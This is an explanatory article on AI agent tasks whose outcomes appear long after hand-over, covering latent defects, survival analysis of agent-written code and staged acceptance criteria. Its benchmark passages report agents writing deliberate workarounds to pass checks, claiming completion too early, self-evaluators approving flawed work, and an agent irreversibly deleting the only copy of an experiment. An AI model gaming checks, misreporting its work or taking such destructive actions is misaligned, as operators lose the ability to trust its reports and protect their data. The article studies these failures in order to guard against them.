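# Tasks whose success becomes observable only long after an AI agent finishes

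## Why an agent can finish a task long before anyone knows it succeeded

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code or records, and uses the results of each action to choose the next one. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets the task and answers for the result. Operators can judge many tasks immediately, such as renaming a thousand files or translating a letter. But an agent can move a company's records to a new database in an afternoon, or draw up a research plan overnight, and the operator may not find out for months whether the work was good. Meanwhile, the operator has to decide whether to accept the work and use it.

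Hand-over is the moment the agent stops work and submits its result. A late outcome is the effect the task was meant to achieve, if that effect becomes visible only weeks, months or years later. The outcome delay is the time from hand-over until somebody can observe whether the task succeeded.

### An afternoon's migration and a broken report

Suppose an online shop has kept its order records in one database for years. Each order is a single long row containing the customer, the goods, the payment and any refund. This layout has become slow and awkward, so the shop asks an agent to move the records to a new one with separate tables for orders, payments and refunds. The agent writes a conversion script, copies every record, and changes the website and the warehouse software to read the new tables. Then it runs tests that compare the number of orders and the total payments in the two layouts,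 and that place and refund a trial order. Every test passes, and the shop switches to the new layout that day, which is day 0.

Nothing goes wrong until day 80, when the quarter ends and an old finance department program runs to total the quarter's refunds for the accounts. It tries to read the refund amount from the old order row, but the column isn't there, so the program stops. It runs only four times a year, no test covers it, and nobody had listed it among the programs that read the order records.

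The fault was in the shop's systems from the first afternoon. A fault that is present at hand-over but has not yet caused a visible failure is a latent defect, a term lawyers also use for buildings and purchased goods. Fenwick Elliott's *D is for Defect* explains that in construction, missing roof tiles are a patent defect because an inspection would normally reveal them, while a latent defect escapes the kind of inspection the parties could reasonably expect. *Part 46* of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation likewise divides defects that exist at the time of acceptance into patent and latent. Under both definitions, whether a defect is latent depends on the inspection. The shop's fault was latent because the shop's tests could not reveal it, but a search of every program for references to the old order row would have exposed it on day 0.

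Some late failures involve no latent defect. If the report had broken because the tax office changed its rules on day 60, the agent would still have handed over sound work.

### Stopping, passing the checks and succeeding

On day 0 the shop knew only that the agent had stopped and the checks had passed, but it acted as if it knew the work had succeeded.

Engineers understand fairly well that an agent can stop without having succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI developer Anthropic, separates the transcript (everything the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end of the attempt). A booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between an action the agent has attempted, a call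 the receiving program has accepted, an effect that has taken hold in the target system, and an effect that somebody has also checked against the relevant requirement. An agent that treats an accepted call as a finished job will report success too early.

The shop's migration would have cleared all of these hurdles. The records really were in the new tables, and the tests compared them with the shop's written requirements. The problem was a gap between those requirements and what the shop actually needed, which included closing its books at the end of the quarter.

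A task's completion criterion is the stated condition under which it counts as done, set and checked by someone other than the agent. Xu and colleagues include such conditions in the definition of a task, along with its objective, constraints, resources and permissions. They also distinguish work for which responsibility ends at delivery from work for which it continues through later events, and they note that this difference has little to do with how long the agent works. Responsibility for a very long run can end at submission, while responsibility for keeping a service within its limits may last a quarter but require only one short run a week. The shop treated its migration as work that ends at delivery, but evidence about the migration was still arriving eleven weeks later.

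A criterion also needs to be enforced, whether by refusing the work, withholding payment or permissions, legal liability, or the signal used to train the model. Most of these are easiest to apply at hand-over. By day 80 the shop has paid for the migration, may have given the agent wider permissions because of it, and can hardly refuse a database that the business has been running on since the spring.

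### A costly module and a barren research direction

A late outcome can be extra work for a developer rather than a crash. Suppose an agent spends an hour writing a module that calculates shipping charges for the same shop. The module keeps working when a developer adds a second carrier and, later, a discount for large orders. The developer then has to add delivery abroad. The module has always met its specification, but every function in it is written for a single currency and a single tax rate, so the developer spends three weeks rewriting it.

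Suppose a laboratory asks an agent which approach it should pursue to make a longer-lasting battery. The agent reads several hundred papers overnight and recommends a coating for the electrodes. The citations are accurate, the reasoning is coherent, and the laboratory's own experts approve the plan. A year of ageing tests then shows that the coating makes no difference. Checks at hand-over are less conclusive for research like this than for code, because unit tests can give code a clear pass or fail, whereas Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether research is even comprehensive. The test result does not prove that the plan was bad either, since a reasonable plan can fail.

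### Where the delay comes from

These cases run late for different reasons, and the reason largely decides what an operator can do about it.

In the migration, the faulty path existed on day 0, but the condition that triggers it is rare, and nothing ran it until the quarter closed. Google had a similar failure in 2025. According to its incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, Google added new code for checking usage quotas on 29 May and released it region by region. The faulty path never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June, a change of that kind with some blank fields spread to every region within seconds and sent the quota software into a crash loop worldwide.

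Timing can also trigger a latent defect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon's account of its October 2025 cloud outage, traces the failure to such a defect in the software that keeps a database service's internet addresses up to date. Several copies of one program apply successive address plans. One copy checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in place, but it ran so slowly that the check was out of date by the time it wrote the plan, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan during cleanup, which removed every address for the service in that region.

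More testing can shorten this kind of delay, often to nothing, if somebody thinks of the trigger. The shop could have set the clock on a test copy to the last day of the quarter and run every scheduled program. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports Google's view that a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on gradually, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. Google formed that view after it knew the trigger. A fault that appears only when two programs run at particular relative speeds is much harder to provoke on purpose.

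In other cases the harm begins at once but accumulates slowly. If the new payment table rounded each foreign order down by a cent, no customer would notice, but after a million orders the shop would be short 10,000 in its own currency. The structure of software can also decay gradually. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs through several stages and tracked how much of the code's complexity was in functions that were already complex. That share rose in 77% of the runs. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 code repositories from real projects. When the agent-written share of a codebase was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a given change in the following month was a repair were about 8% higher. Other differences between busy and quiet months could explain part of this association.

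Testing helps with slow harm when a tester can speed up the accumulation or measure it precisely. Replaying a million old orders overnight would turn the missing cents into a visible sum. Bad structure is harder to test for, because the tester can measure the trend but has to guess at what point it will start to cost money.

The shipping module's result depends on later work by others, because there is no extension to judge until a developer tries to add foreign deliveries. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart in a small library that reads timetables for scheduled programs. An agent had to make the library run under Python 3, which had dropped some older names. The human developer had redefined those names once for the whole module, while the agent replaced them only in the places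 its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, other people's additions relied on the module-wide definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the request.

An operator can get some of this evidence sooner by making a plausible later change straight away and seeing how much work it takes, though the test is only as good as the guess about what people will want. The crontab library should not be taken as typical of all agent-written code. Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage in building on an agent's earlier work when it still passed all the earlier tests. But *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, a 2026 comparison across four benchmarks, found that building on agent code lowers later success more often than building on human code does. Much of the trouble that Pan and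 colleagues found could have been detected early, because two-thirds of the codebases that agents inherited from their own earlier work were already failing tests for earlier tasks. The experiment hid those tests from the agents, but an operator who had them could have found the failures by running them at hand-over.

The laboratory can't know whether the battery plan worked until the cells have aged, and more testing of the plan won't shorten that wait. Similarly, if a price change's success depends on whether customers come back next year, nobody can confirm it before then. More reviewers may find a mistake in the reasoning, but they can't observe the result. The laboratory can run a smaller experiment sooner or look for an early sign that predicts the later result, but either gives it a forecast rather than the answer.

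### What agents add to an old problem

Builders, surgeons and software contractors all hand over work before its full effects are known. Agents make this problem worse, most obviously because they work fast. GPT-5.5, one of the models that Orlanski and colleagues tested, took about six minutes on average for each stage of a program. If a human team had needed four months to move the shop's records, a quarter would have ended during the project. The refund report might well have broken then, on a trial copy, while the people who designed the new layout were still working on the project. When an agent finishes in an afternoon, the entire wait comes after hand-over.

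Agents also produce more changes. They now open pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase, submitted for review) under their own names, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 accepted ones, from agents and people, for 90 days each. The number of unproven changes grows with both the rate of change and the delay. If an operator accepts *n* changes a day and the outcome of each takes *d* days to learn, then *n* × *d* changes are in use at any moment with their outcomes unknown. With a delay of 80 days, one change a week leaves about eleven unproven changes in use, and ten a day leaves 800. If one in a hundred of those 800 carries a latent defect, eight defects are in use at any time. Review does not keep up because, as Xia and Miller argue, human labour no longer limits the writing of code, but review still depends on people understanding it. Within 180 days, bug fixes had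 changed 4.0% of agent-written lines in their sample, against 2.7% of human-written ones.

The agent that did a task may not be around when the outcome arrives. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that agents do only about 17% of the later maintenance on files they created. Xia and Miller counted changed lines instead and put the agents' share at nearly half, but people still made more than half of the bug fixes to agent code in their data. Even when an agent does return, it may run on a different model. The comparison by Orlanski and colleagues includes Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, which gives some idea of how quickly new versions appear. By day 80 the shop may have moved to a newer model, and it can't simply infer that model's reliability from the old one's record. Any lesson a developer takes from the broken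 report and uses in training will then reach a later model, not the one that did the work. The model that moved the order records also has no reputation to protect and no business to sue, as a builder whose roof leaks after a year usually would, so any pressure from the late failure has to fall on the companies and people around it.

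## Estimating how late failures will appear

Before the shop decides how long to watch its new database, it needs to estimate how long faults in such work usually stay hidden. Nobody can know this migration's outcome delay on day 0, but the shop can estimate the distribution of delays across similar work, such as the share of failures that appear within a week, a month or a year. Its best evidence is its own record of earlier changes, with the day of each change and the day somebody noticed any failure.

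### Counting the changes that have not failed yet

Such a record is always unfinished. Suppose the shop has made ten comparable database changes. Four failed, on days 6, 20, 45 and 80 after hand-over. The other six still work. The shop made them at different times, so it has watched them for 15, 30, 60, 100, 120 and 150 days. Statisticians call these six observations right-censored, meaning that any failure would come after the last day observed, at a time the shop doesn't know.

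The median delay of the four failures, 32.5 days, underestimates the typical delay because the slowest failures have not yet been recorded. Dividing four failures by ten changes gives a failure rate of 40%, but this wrongly counts a change observed for only 15 days as a permanent success.

The Kaplan-Meier method (1958) counts each change for as long as the shop has watched it. Days are numbered from when each change was made. For each day on which a change failed, the shop counts the changes that were still working and under observation just beforehand (the number at risk) and calculates the share that survived that day. Multiplying these shares up to day t gives the survival curve S(t), the estimated chance that a change still works after t days.

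| Day | At risk | Failures | Share getting through | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.788 |
| 45 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.656 |
| 80 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.492 |

The number at risk drops by two from row to row because one change has failed and another's observation period has ended. By day 80 the estimated share of failures is 51%, and the median delay is 80 days instead of 32.5. The curve also shows that a change that has gone 30 days without failing has a chance of 1 − 0.492/0.788, or about 38%, of failing by day 80.

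Ten changes are too few for a precise estimate. The usual approximate 95% interval for survival at day 80 runs from about 12% to 86%. The method also assumes that changes leave observation for reasons unrelated to their risk of failure. If the shop tends to replace its riskiest changes before they fail, the curve will overestimate survival. The record contains no information beyond day 150.

Studies of agents' code face the same problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examines repairs made in the 30 days after a project merged (accepted) an agent's pull request. Only 4,505 of the 6,774 pull requests had a full 30 days of history, so the paper's simple percentages leave out a third of the sample. The paper also includes a survival curve, which can use requests with shorter histories.

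### What a quiet month is worth

When the record is too thin for a curve, the shop can assume a shape. The simplest is the exponential, under which a hidden defect is equally likely to show itself on each new day, given that it hasn't done so yet. If the median delay is m days, the share of defects that have shown by day t is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

With a median of 90 days, 5% of defects show by day 7 and 21% by day 30.

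Suppose the shop puts the chance of a latent defect at p on day 0, and assumes that every defect eventually causes a failure and that sound work never does. After t quiet days, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance as

p(1 − F(t)) / [p(1 − F(t)) + (1 − p)].

If p is 10%, the numerator after thirty days is 0.1 × 0.794, or 0.079, and the denominator is 0.079 + 0.9. Dividing gives 0.081, so thirty days without a complaint lower the chance of a latent defect from 10% to about 8%.

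| Quiet days | Defects that would have shown | Remaining chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 7 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 21% | 8.1% |
| 90 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 180 | 75% | 2.7% |
| 311 | 91% | 1.0% |

A month without a failure lowers the chance of a defect only slightly, because 79 out of 100 defective changes would also show no failure in that time. To get the chance down to 1%, the shop would have to wait 311 days, more than three times the median delay. If half of all defects showed within 10 days, thirty days without a failure would bring the chance down to 1.4%.

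### Failures that follow a calendar

The exponential assumption fails for the refund report, which could not have broken before day 80. On day 79 the formula would have put the remaining chance at 5.7%, even though the quiet days had given no evidence about the quarter-end programs. The quiet days before Google's quota failure were just as uninformative. For faults like these, the shop should count the occasions when they could appear, such as quarter-ends or refunds on foreign orders, instead of days.

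Most work carries several kinds of risk, which the shop can calculate separately. Suppose 6 of the 10 percentage points come from defects in everyday functions, which take a median of 10 days to appear, and 4 come from defects in programs that run at quarter-end. After 30 days without a failure, the 6 points have shrunk to 0.75 and the 4 points are unchanged. The remaining chance of a defect is 4.75 / (4.75 + 90), or 5.0%, and more than four-fifths of it is quarter-end risk. Waiting until day 79 would hardly reduce it further, but running the quarter-end programs on a test copy could remove most of it in an afternoon.

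Real repairs also don't arrive at a constant rate. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, half of the fixes in the first 30 days came in the first week, for agents and people alike. At a slow, constant rate, only about a quarter would have. A mixture of faults would produce this pattern, with some appearing as soon as anyone uses the code and others only under rare conditions. If so, a first week without failures is good evidence against the first kind of fault but weak evidence against the second. An operator who fits an exponential curve to the first few weeks of failures will probably underestimate how many are still to come.

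### How long agent-written lines stay unchanged

An operator without its own records may want to borrow figures from published studies. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) applied survival analysis to code in public repositories. The latest revision of their paper covers 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories. Five coding agents opened 1,467 of those requests, and people opened the rest. A line's survival time runs from the merge until a later change touches the line. Lines still untouched on 31 December 2025 are censored, and every line has at least 150 days of observation.

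Later changes touched 28.0% of the lines written by agents and 34.5% of those written by humans. The researchers compared speeds using a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which still-untouched agent lines change divided by the rate for human lines in the same repository. The ratio was 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.93, so agent lines changed later on average. It was 1.01 in the first two weeks, when the two rates were nearly equal, and 0.65 after day 90. Over the first 90 days, agent lines stayed untouched an average of only 0.8 days longer than human lines, a difference well within the margin of error.

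Most lines had no recorded change, so a typical time to modification is easier to give for files. About four in five of the files that agents had worked on changed again. Of those, 15% changed within a day, 40% within a week and 67% within a month, so the median is between a week and a month. An exponential curve drawn through the 40% mark would have reached 89% by day 30, so these changes are also concentrated early, with a long tail.

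The comparison between agents and people depends on how the researchers weight the code. Their main analysis gives every pull request equal weight, however many lines it adds. Without this rule, a few huge requests dominate. One contains 42% of all the lines from Devin, one of the five agents. The unweighted ratio is 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), which shows no clear difference between agents and people. The main analysis also excludes generated files and third-party code copied into a project. Including them in the unweighted count raises the share of human lines that were modified from 30.1% to 50.3% but barely changes the agents' share. Results also vary by agent. The agents' lower rate comes from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, while Devin's lines changed about as soon as human ones, and Cursor and Claude Code had too few requests to judge.

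Authorship is uncertain too, because a developer may add code to an agent's pull request. Rahman and Shihab audited a sample of these requests and found that the agent had made substantive changes in 87.3% of them. Removing those that turned out to be human work left the ratio almost unchanged, at 0.84. The audit can't correct the opposite error, in which a developer uses AI without disclosing it.

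None of these figures is a failure rate. The researchers classified the later changes by the words in their descriptions and did not check the method by hand. They counted 35.6% of the changes to agent lines as bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human lines. Developers made most of the other changes to add features, tidy up or update the project's environment. Work can also fail without any of its lines changing. The shop could repair the refund report by changing the old finance program to read the new tables, and every line of the agent's conversion script would then count as surviving. Code that nobody runs would also count as surviving.

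A file's size and its number of changes over the previous three months were better predictors of whether it would change again than the code in it. Nothing the researchers tried predicted well when the file would change, but recent changes to it were the strongest signal. The shop should therefore group its past changes by the part of the system they touched, because a delay measured on a busy checkout page may be a poor guide to a finance program that nobody has edited for years.

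### Repairs, lingering warnings and slower projects

Verified repairs are closer to what the shop wants to measure. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of agents' pull requests were followed by a fix that edited the same files. They then had people and a language model check whether each fix repaired something the earlier request had introduced. Only 4.5% of the agents' requests had a verified fix, so counting every fix to the same files would have overstated the problem about fivefold. Within the same repositories and months, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's request as for a human's.

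Xia and Miller help explain how code can need more repairs without changing more often. They treated the possible reasons for changing a line as competing risks, because once a developer has rewritten a line to add a feature, nobody can fix a bug in the original. Across all reasons, the hazard ratio for agent lines relative to human lines was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so they found no clear difference. For corrective changes alone, it was 1.49, while changes to style and formatting were only about half as likely for agent lines. By the end of the study, 75.8% of agent lines had survived, against 65.6% of human lines, but these raw counts are misleading because the agent lines were younger on the whole and had spent less time at risk.

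Some faults stay in the code unrepaired. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis tools, which inspect code without executing it, before and after 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) by AI assistants. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366. Most issues were untidy patterns that make code harder to maintain, while 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% security problems. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code.

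In that study, "survival" means that a suspected fault remains in the code. The figure doesn't give a delay, because Liu and colleagues checked whether each issue was gone by the latest version, not when it was removed. Of the issues more than nine months old, 22.8% remained, against 21.3% of those under three months old, whereas a steady rate of removal would have left a smaller share of the older ones. Perhaps developers remove most issues early and leave the rest alone, though the older and newer groups also come from different mixes of projects. Individual cases vary widely. In one project, a maintainer took 42 days to remove an undefined variable that crashed one function whenever it ran. In another, a web request without a time limit has been in the code since December 2024 and will cause trouble only if the remote service stops responding.

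A late failure can also appear as slower work across a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) compared 806 repositories that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. The adopters added far more code at first, but the gain faded after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by about 42%, and both increases lasted. Most of the extra warnings came from the growth in code, but complexity was still about 9% higher after the researchers adjusted for size. Projects with rising complexity went on to add code more slowly. A study of individual lines would miss this slowdown, because it affects whatever the developers write next.

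### Why the studies seem to disagree

Read by their headlines, these studies contradict one another. Most of the conflict comes from what each one follows and which event it counts.

| Study | Follows | Counts | Observation | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Shihab | Added lines | Any later change | At least 150 days | Changed later, if each request has equal weight |
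| Xia and Miller | Added lines | Any change, by purpose | Up to 13 months | Similar overall, more bug fixes |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged requests | Verified fixes | 30 days | 1.62 times the odds |
| *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* | New files | Later commits | Six months | Fewer commits, smaller share of fixes |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Merged requests | Signs of a revert | 90 days | Lower for Codex, higher for Devin |
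| Liu and colleagues | Code issues | Presence in latest version | Varies with age | No human comparison |
| He and colleagues | Whole projects | Warnings and complexity | Monthly, to August 2025 | More of both than in projects without Cursor |

The unit of measurement alone can change a result several times over. For the same agents' work, Rahman and Shihab found later changes to 28% of lines and 84% of files, because one edited line marks the whole file as changed. The choice of agent matters almost as much. *Not All Agents Are Equal* looked for commits described as reverts, which undo earlier work, in the main file each request had touched. It found them after 6.1% of Codex's requests, 11.5% of human requests and 14.5% of Devin's, so an average over all agents depends mostly on which products are in the sample.

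The window also affects who appears to do the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked at repairs within a month, when a developer may still be using the agent on the same task, and found that the same agent product opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to its own work. In the six-month file study, people did most of the later work, but that study covers every kind of later work, not only repairs, and leaves out Codex, whose commits the researchers could not identify.

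In the six-month study, bug fixes made up a smaller share of commits to agents' files (11.7%) than to human files (16.8%), whereas Xia and Miller found the reverse for lines. The two teams chose their projects differently and used different classifiers, but nobody has tested whether these differences explain the disagreement. The studies are also not fully independent, because four of them draw on the same public collection of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The agents in that collection are now several generations old.

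The shop can rely more safely on the pattern in these results than on the exact numbers. Repairs to both agent and human code cluster in the first weeks, followed by a long tail. The 4.5% figure describes popular open-source projects over 30 days, a window that would have excluded the refund report on day 80. The shop should therefore use its own records for everyday faults and add the dates of rare events by hand, starting with the ends of the quarter and the financial year.

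## Writing a completion criterion in stages

The shop needs to use the new database long before the quarter ends, but it doesn't have to declare the migration finished on day 0. It can replace the single "done" with three stages. At hand-over, the agent submits its work. At provisional acceptance, the shop puts the work into use but can withdraw acceptance if later evidence shows problems. Final acceptance closes the task after an observation window, which ends once a set period has passed or a list of events has occurred.

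For each stage, the shop writes down what evidence it needs, who decides, what the agent can no longer change, and what reopens the task.

| | Hand-over | Provisional acceptance | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agent's checks pass and its record of the work is complete | Checks by somebody else also pass, and the old layout still exists | Every listed event has happened, and somebody has checked the result |
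| Who decides | The agent chooses when to submit, and a separate checker decides whether the submission is complete | A named person who answers for the live system | The person who needs the late outcome, here the finance manager |
| Closed to the agent | The submitted version, as well as the criterion and acceptance tests, which it could never edit | Live records, the old layout and the alarms | The whole system |
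| What reopens the task | A failed check or a missing item | A failure caused by the work, or a recorded assumption that proves false | Nothing, because a later fault becomes a new task |

The agent loses access in stages because its later changes could make earlier evidence unreliable. If it is still tidying the conversion script on day 10, the first ten days without problems are little evidence that the current version works. Any repair therefore counts as a new submission and goes through hand-over again. The finance manager makes the final decision because an engineer can see that the refund report ran but may not notice that its total is wrong.

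Only faults in the submitted work reopen the task, so a change in the tax rules would require new work, but the migration would stay provisionally accepted. After final acceptance, someone may still be liable for a fault, but the shop no longer lists the migration as open work.

The shop can track all this by giving each requirement a status. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) describes an agent program that marks each requirement as pending, verified or invalidated. Only evidence from a separate verifier can change the mark, and later evidence can invalidate a requirement that had passed. On the shop's list, "totals agree" could be verified on day 0 while "quarter-end report is correct" stayed pending. The shop would give final acceptance only when nothing was pending. The program raised one small model's success rate on desktop tasks from 27.0% to 46.9%, and the strongest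 model's from 75.2% to 78.9%. It also changed how the agents planned and recovered from errors, so the gains can't all be attributed to the status marks.

### How agents misjudge completion

Agents often submit work that isn't finished. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler. In results from June 2026, each of the 13 combinations of model and agent software succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts. A language model then sorted 526 of the failures by cause. It attributed 40 (7.6%) to stopping too early and 21 (4.0%) to poor checking by the agent. Another 165 ran out of time.

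Early stopping was a small part of the problem. The largest group, 219 failures, were submissions that did not work. The agent's own testing had some weakness in all but two of the 526 failures, and Desai and colleagues think better tests could plausibly have exposed the fault before submission. The count of early stops may be somewhat low, because any failure with signs of cheating went into a separate category.

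Keeping the acceptance tests out of the agent's reach guards against cheating. In the benchmark's 1,300 attempts, 132 submissions contained a deliberate workaround for the checks, and the benchmark's defences caught all of them. In most projects, agents could see some tests, but stricter hidden tests decided the score. The shop can do the same by withholding a few comparisons of old and new records from the agent.

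A submission can also pass its tests after the agent has done damage elsewhere. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes from 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. It reports 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three-quarters were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Such actions occurred in at most one run in 39, and the two language models that judged them disagreed more about these cases than about other questions. But a simple text search missed 77% of them, so the shop can't rely on scanning the agent's log for words like "delete". It should compare the files, tables and backups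 that existed before the run with those that exist afterwards.

Failure is hard to detect from the end of a run. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. The agent never noticed its first mistake in 38.5% of the runs where that mistake could be identified.

Agents also leave most of their checking until late. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (October 2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues divided the output of 193 runs into duties such as planning, acting and verifying. Verification took up at most 14% of the output. It was nearly absent at the start and peaked just before the agent stopped. The pass rate was 36% in the third of runs with the least verification and 74% in the third with the most. Part of that gap may come from easier tasks, which leave an agent more time to check.

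All three studies scored the work when the agent stopped or soon afterwards. They show that an agent's report of success is weak evidence even about facts someone could check the same day, but they contain no evidence about the months after hand-over.

### What Anthropic advises for long runs

Anthropic's engineering guidance addresses the same problem by defining "done" in advance. In one of its designs, a coding agent and an evaluator agent agree on a "sprint contract" before each piece of work. The coding agent proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. One contract, for the level editor in a program for making video games, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would.

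Even with the two roles separated, the evaluator was too lenient at first. Agents had praised their own mediocre work, and early versions of the evaluator found real problems but approved the work anyway. The engineer had to read its logs and correct its instructions over several rounds, and some deeply nested bugs still got through. A shop that uses a second agent to check the migration should first test the checker on work with known faults.

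The advice also changes with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when a long session approached the limit of the text it could process, but Opus 4.5 largely did not. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into sprints and evaluated it once, at the end. The evaluator was still worth using on tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone. Figures for early stopping therefore go out of date quickly, and those from June 2026 may not describe the agents the shop uses now.

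Anthropic has built similar checks into its products. Its *Define outcomes* explains how to write a rubric, which a grader applies in a separate context window, away from the reasoning of the agent that did the work. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Outcomes*, is that agents are good at producing things that "look done". In Anthropic's coding tool, a user can also set a goal. A model checks after every turn whether the agent has met it, and the goal clears automatically once it has. One of Anthropic's sample goals is to migrate a module until every place that calls it compiles and the tests pass. The shop's migration could have met a condition like that on day 0 with the refund report already broken, so these tools help with hand-over but leave the later stages to the operator.

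### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Some operators may want a senior person to decide at provisional acceptance. In March 2026 the press reported that Amazon had started requiring this for code changes involving AI, which Amazon denied.

The reports followed four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Fortune (2026) also lists senior sign-off among the measures in an email reportedly written by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president.

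Amazon then published a correction on 11 March, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reporting complicates the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for the meeting about the outages, and that the later one omitted a reference to AI-assisted changes. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary tightening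 across roughly 335 systems. Amazon may have considered the sign-off rule and dropped it, or applied something narrower, but the published accounts don't settle the matter. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November the company had revised its engineering guidelines to stress results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

A sign-off rule would give the shop a named person to answer for the decision. It might also bring in someone who remembers that finance runs its own programs at quarter-end. But a senior engineer who reviews the migration on day 0 has only the evidence available that day. The wiki incident suggests also asking at sign-off where the agent got its facts and how old they were.

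### Ending the window on events

The simplest observation window ends on a set date, which is easy to schedule and enforce, but the date may have nothing to do with the fault. A 60-day window for the shop's migration would have closed 20 days before the refund report broke. A 90-day window would have caught the failure, but only because of when the migration took place. If the shop had switched on 1 July, the quarter would have ended on 30 September, day 91, one day after the window closed.

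An event-based window stays open until certain events have happened, such as the first quarter-end, the first peak in orders and the first failover (a switch to the standby database when the main one stops working). This suits rare triggers because, as the earlier calculation of risk showed, days without problems provide no evidence about a program that hasn't run. It also requires less knowledge than a test does. The shop can write "first quarter-end" in the criterion knowing only that its accounts close four times a year, whereas somebody had to know that the refund report existed to test it on day 0.

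One event can provide more evidence than weeks of waiting. In the earlier example that separated everyday from quarter-end risk, 79 days without a failure lower the chance of a defect from 10% to about 4.3%, and nearly all of the remaining risk is in the quarter-end programs. Suppose a quarter-end exposes nine in ten of the faults in those programs. If the quarter-end reports are correct and nothing else has failed by day 100, the chance of a defect drops to about 0.4%.

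Events have drawbacks too, because some never happen, and a fault that grows slowly, such as a cent lost on each foreign order, doesn't appear on any single day. The shop can check for slow faults after a set volume, for instance by comparing totals after the first 10,000 foreign orders. If an event is rare, the shop can trigger it deliberately. A planned failover on a quiet morning is better evidence than a year of waiting for a real one. An early measurement can replace a late event only if past cases show that it predicts the result.

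Most criteria should therefore combine events with two dates. Let *m* be the shortest window the shop will allow, *L* the longest, and *e*₁ to *e*ₖ the days on which somebody has checked the result of each listed event. The window closes on day

min(*L*, max(*m*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ)).

Suppose the window must last at least 30 days and at most 180. The shop checks a planned failover on day 14, a busy sale on day 45 and the quarter-end report on day 100, and the window closes that day. If the sale doesn't take place until day 250, the window closes on day 180 with the sale unchecked, and somebody has to decide what to do about it.

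The minimum period is meant to catch everyday faults, most of which would show within 30 days. Amazon's reported 90-day reset is a control whose only end condition is a date. That may be reasonable for extra caution across hundreds of systems, but a 90-day period can miss a retailer's busiest season.

### The record the agent leaves

Somebody else may have to repair the work on day 80, so the agent should write down what it assumed, which conditions it did not test, and what a late failure would probably look like.

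| Entry | What the agent writes | What the shop does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Only the 14 programs on the main server's schedule read the order records. Source: the schedule, as of day 0 | Searches a year of database access logs for other readers |
| Assumption | Every refund belongs to exactly one payment. Source: a comment in the old code, three years old | Counts the refunds that break the rule |
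| Untested condition | Quarter-end and year-end runs, more than 200 orders a minute, failover | Adds each one to the event list or tests it now |
| Expected late sign | A program stops because it can't find a column | Sends such errors to the owner of the migration |
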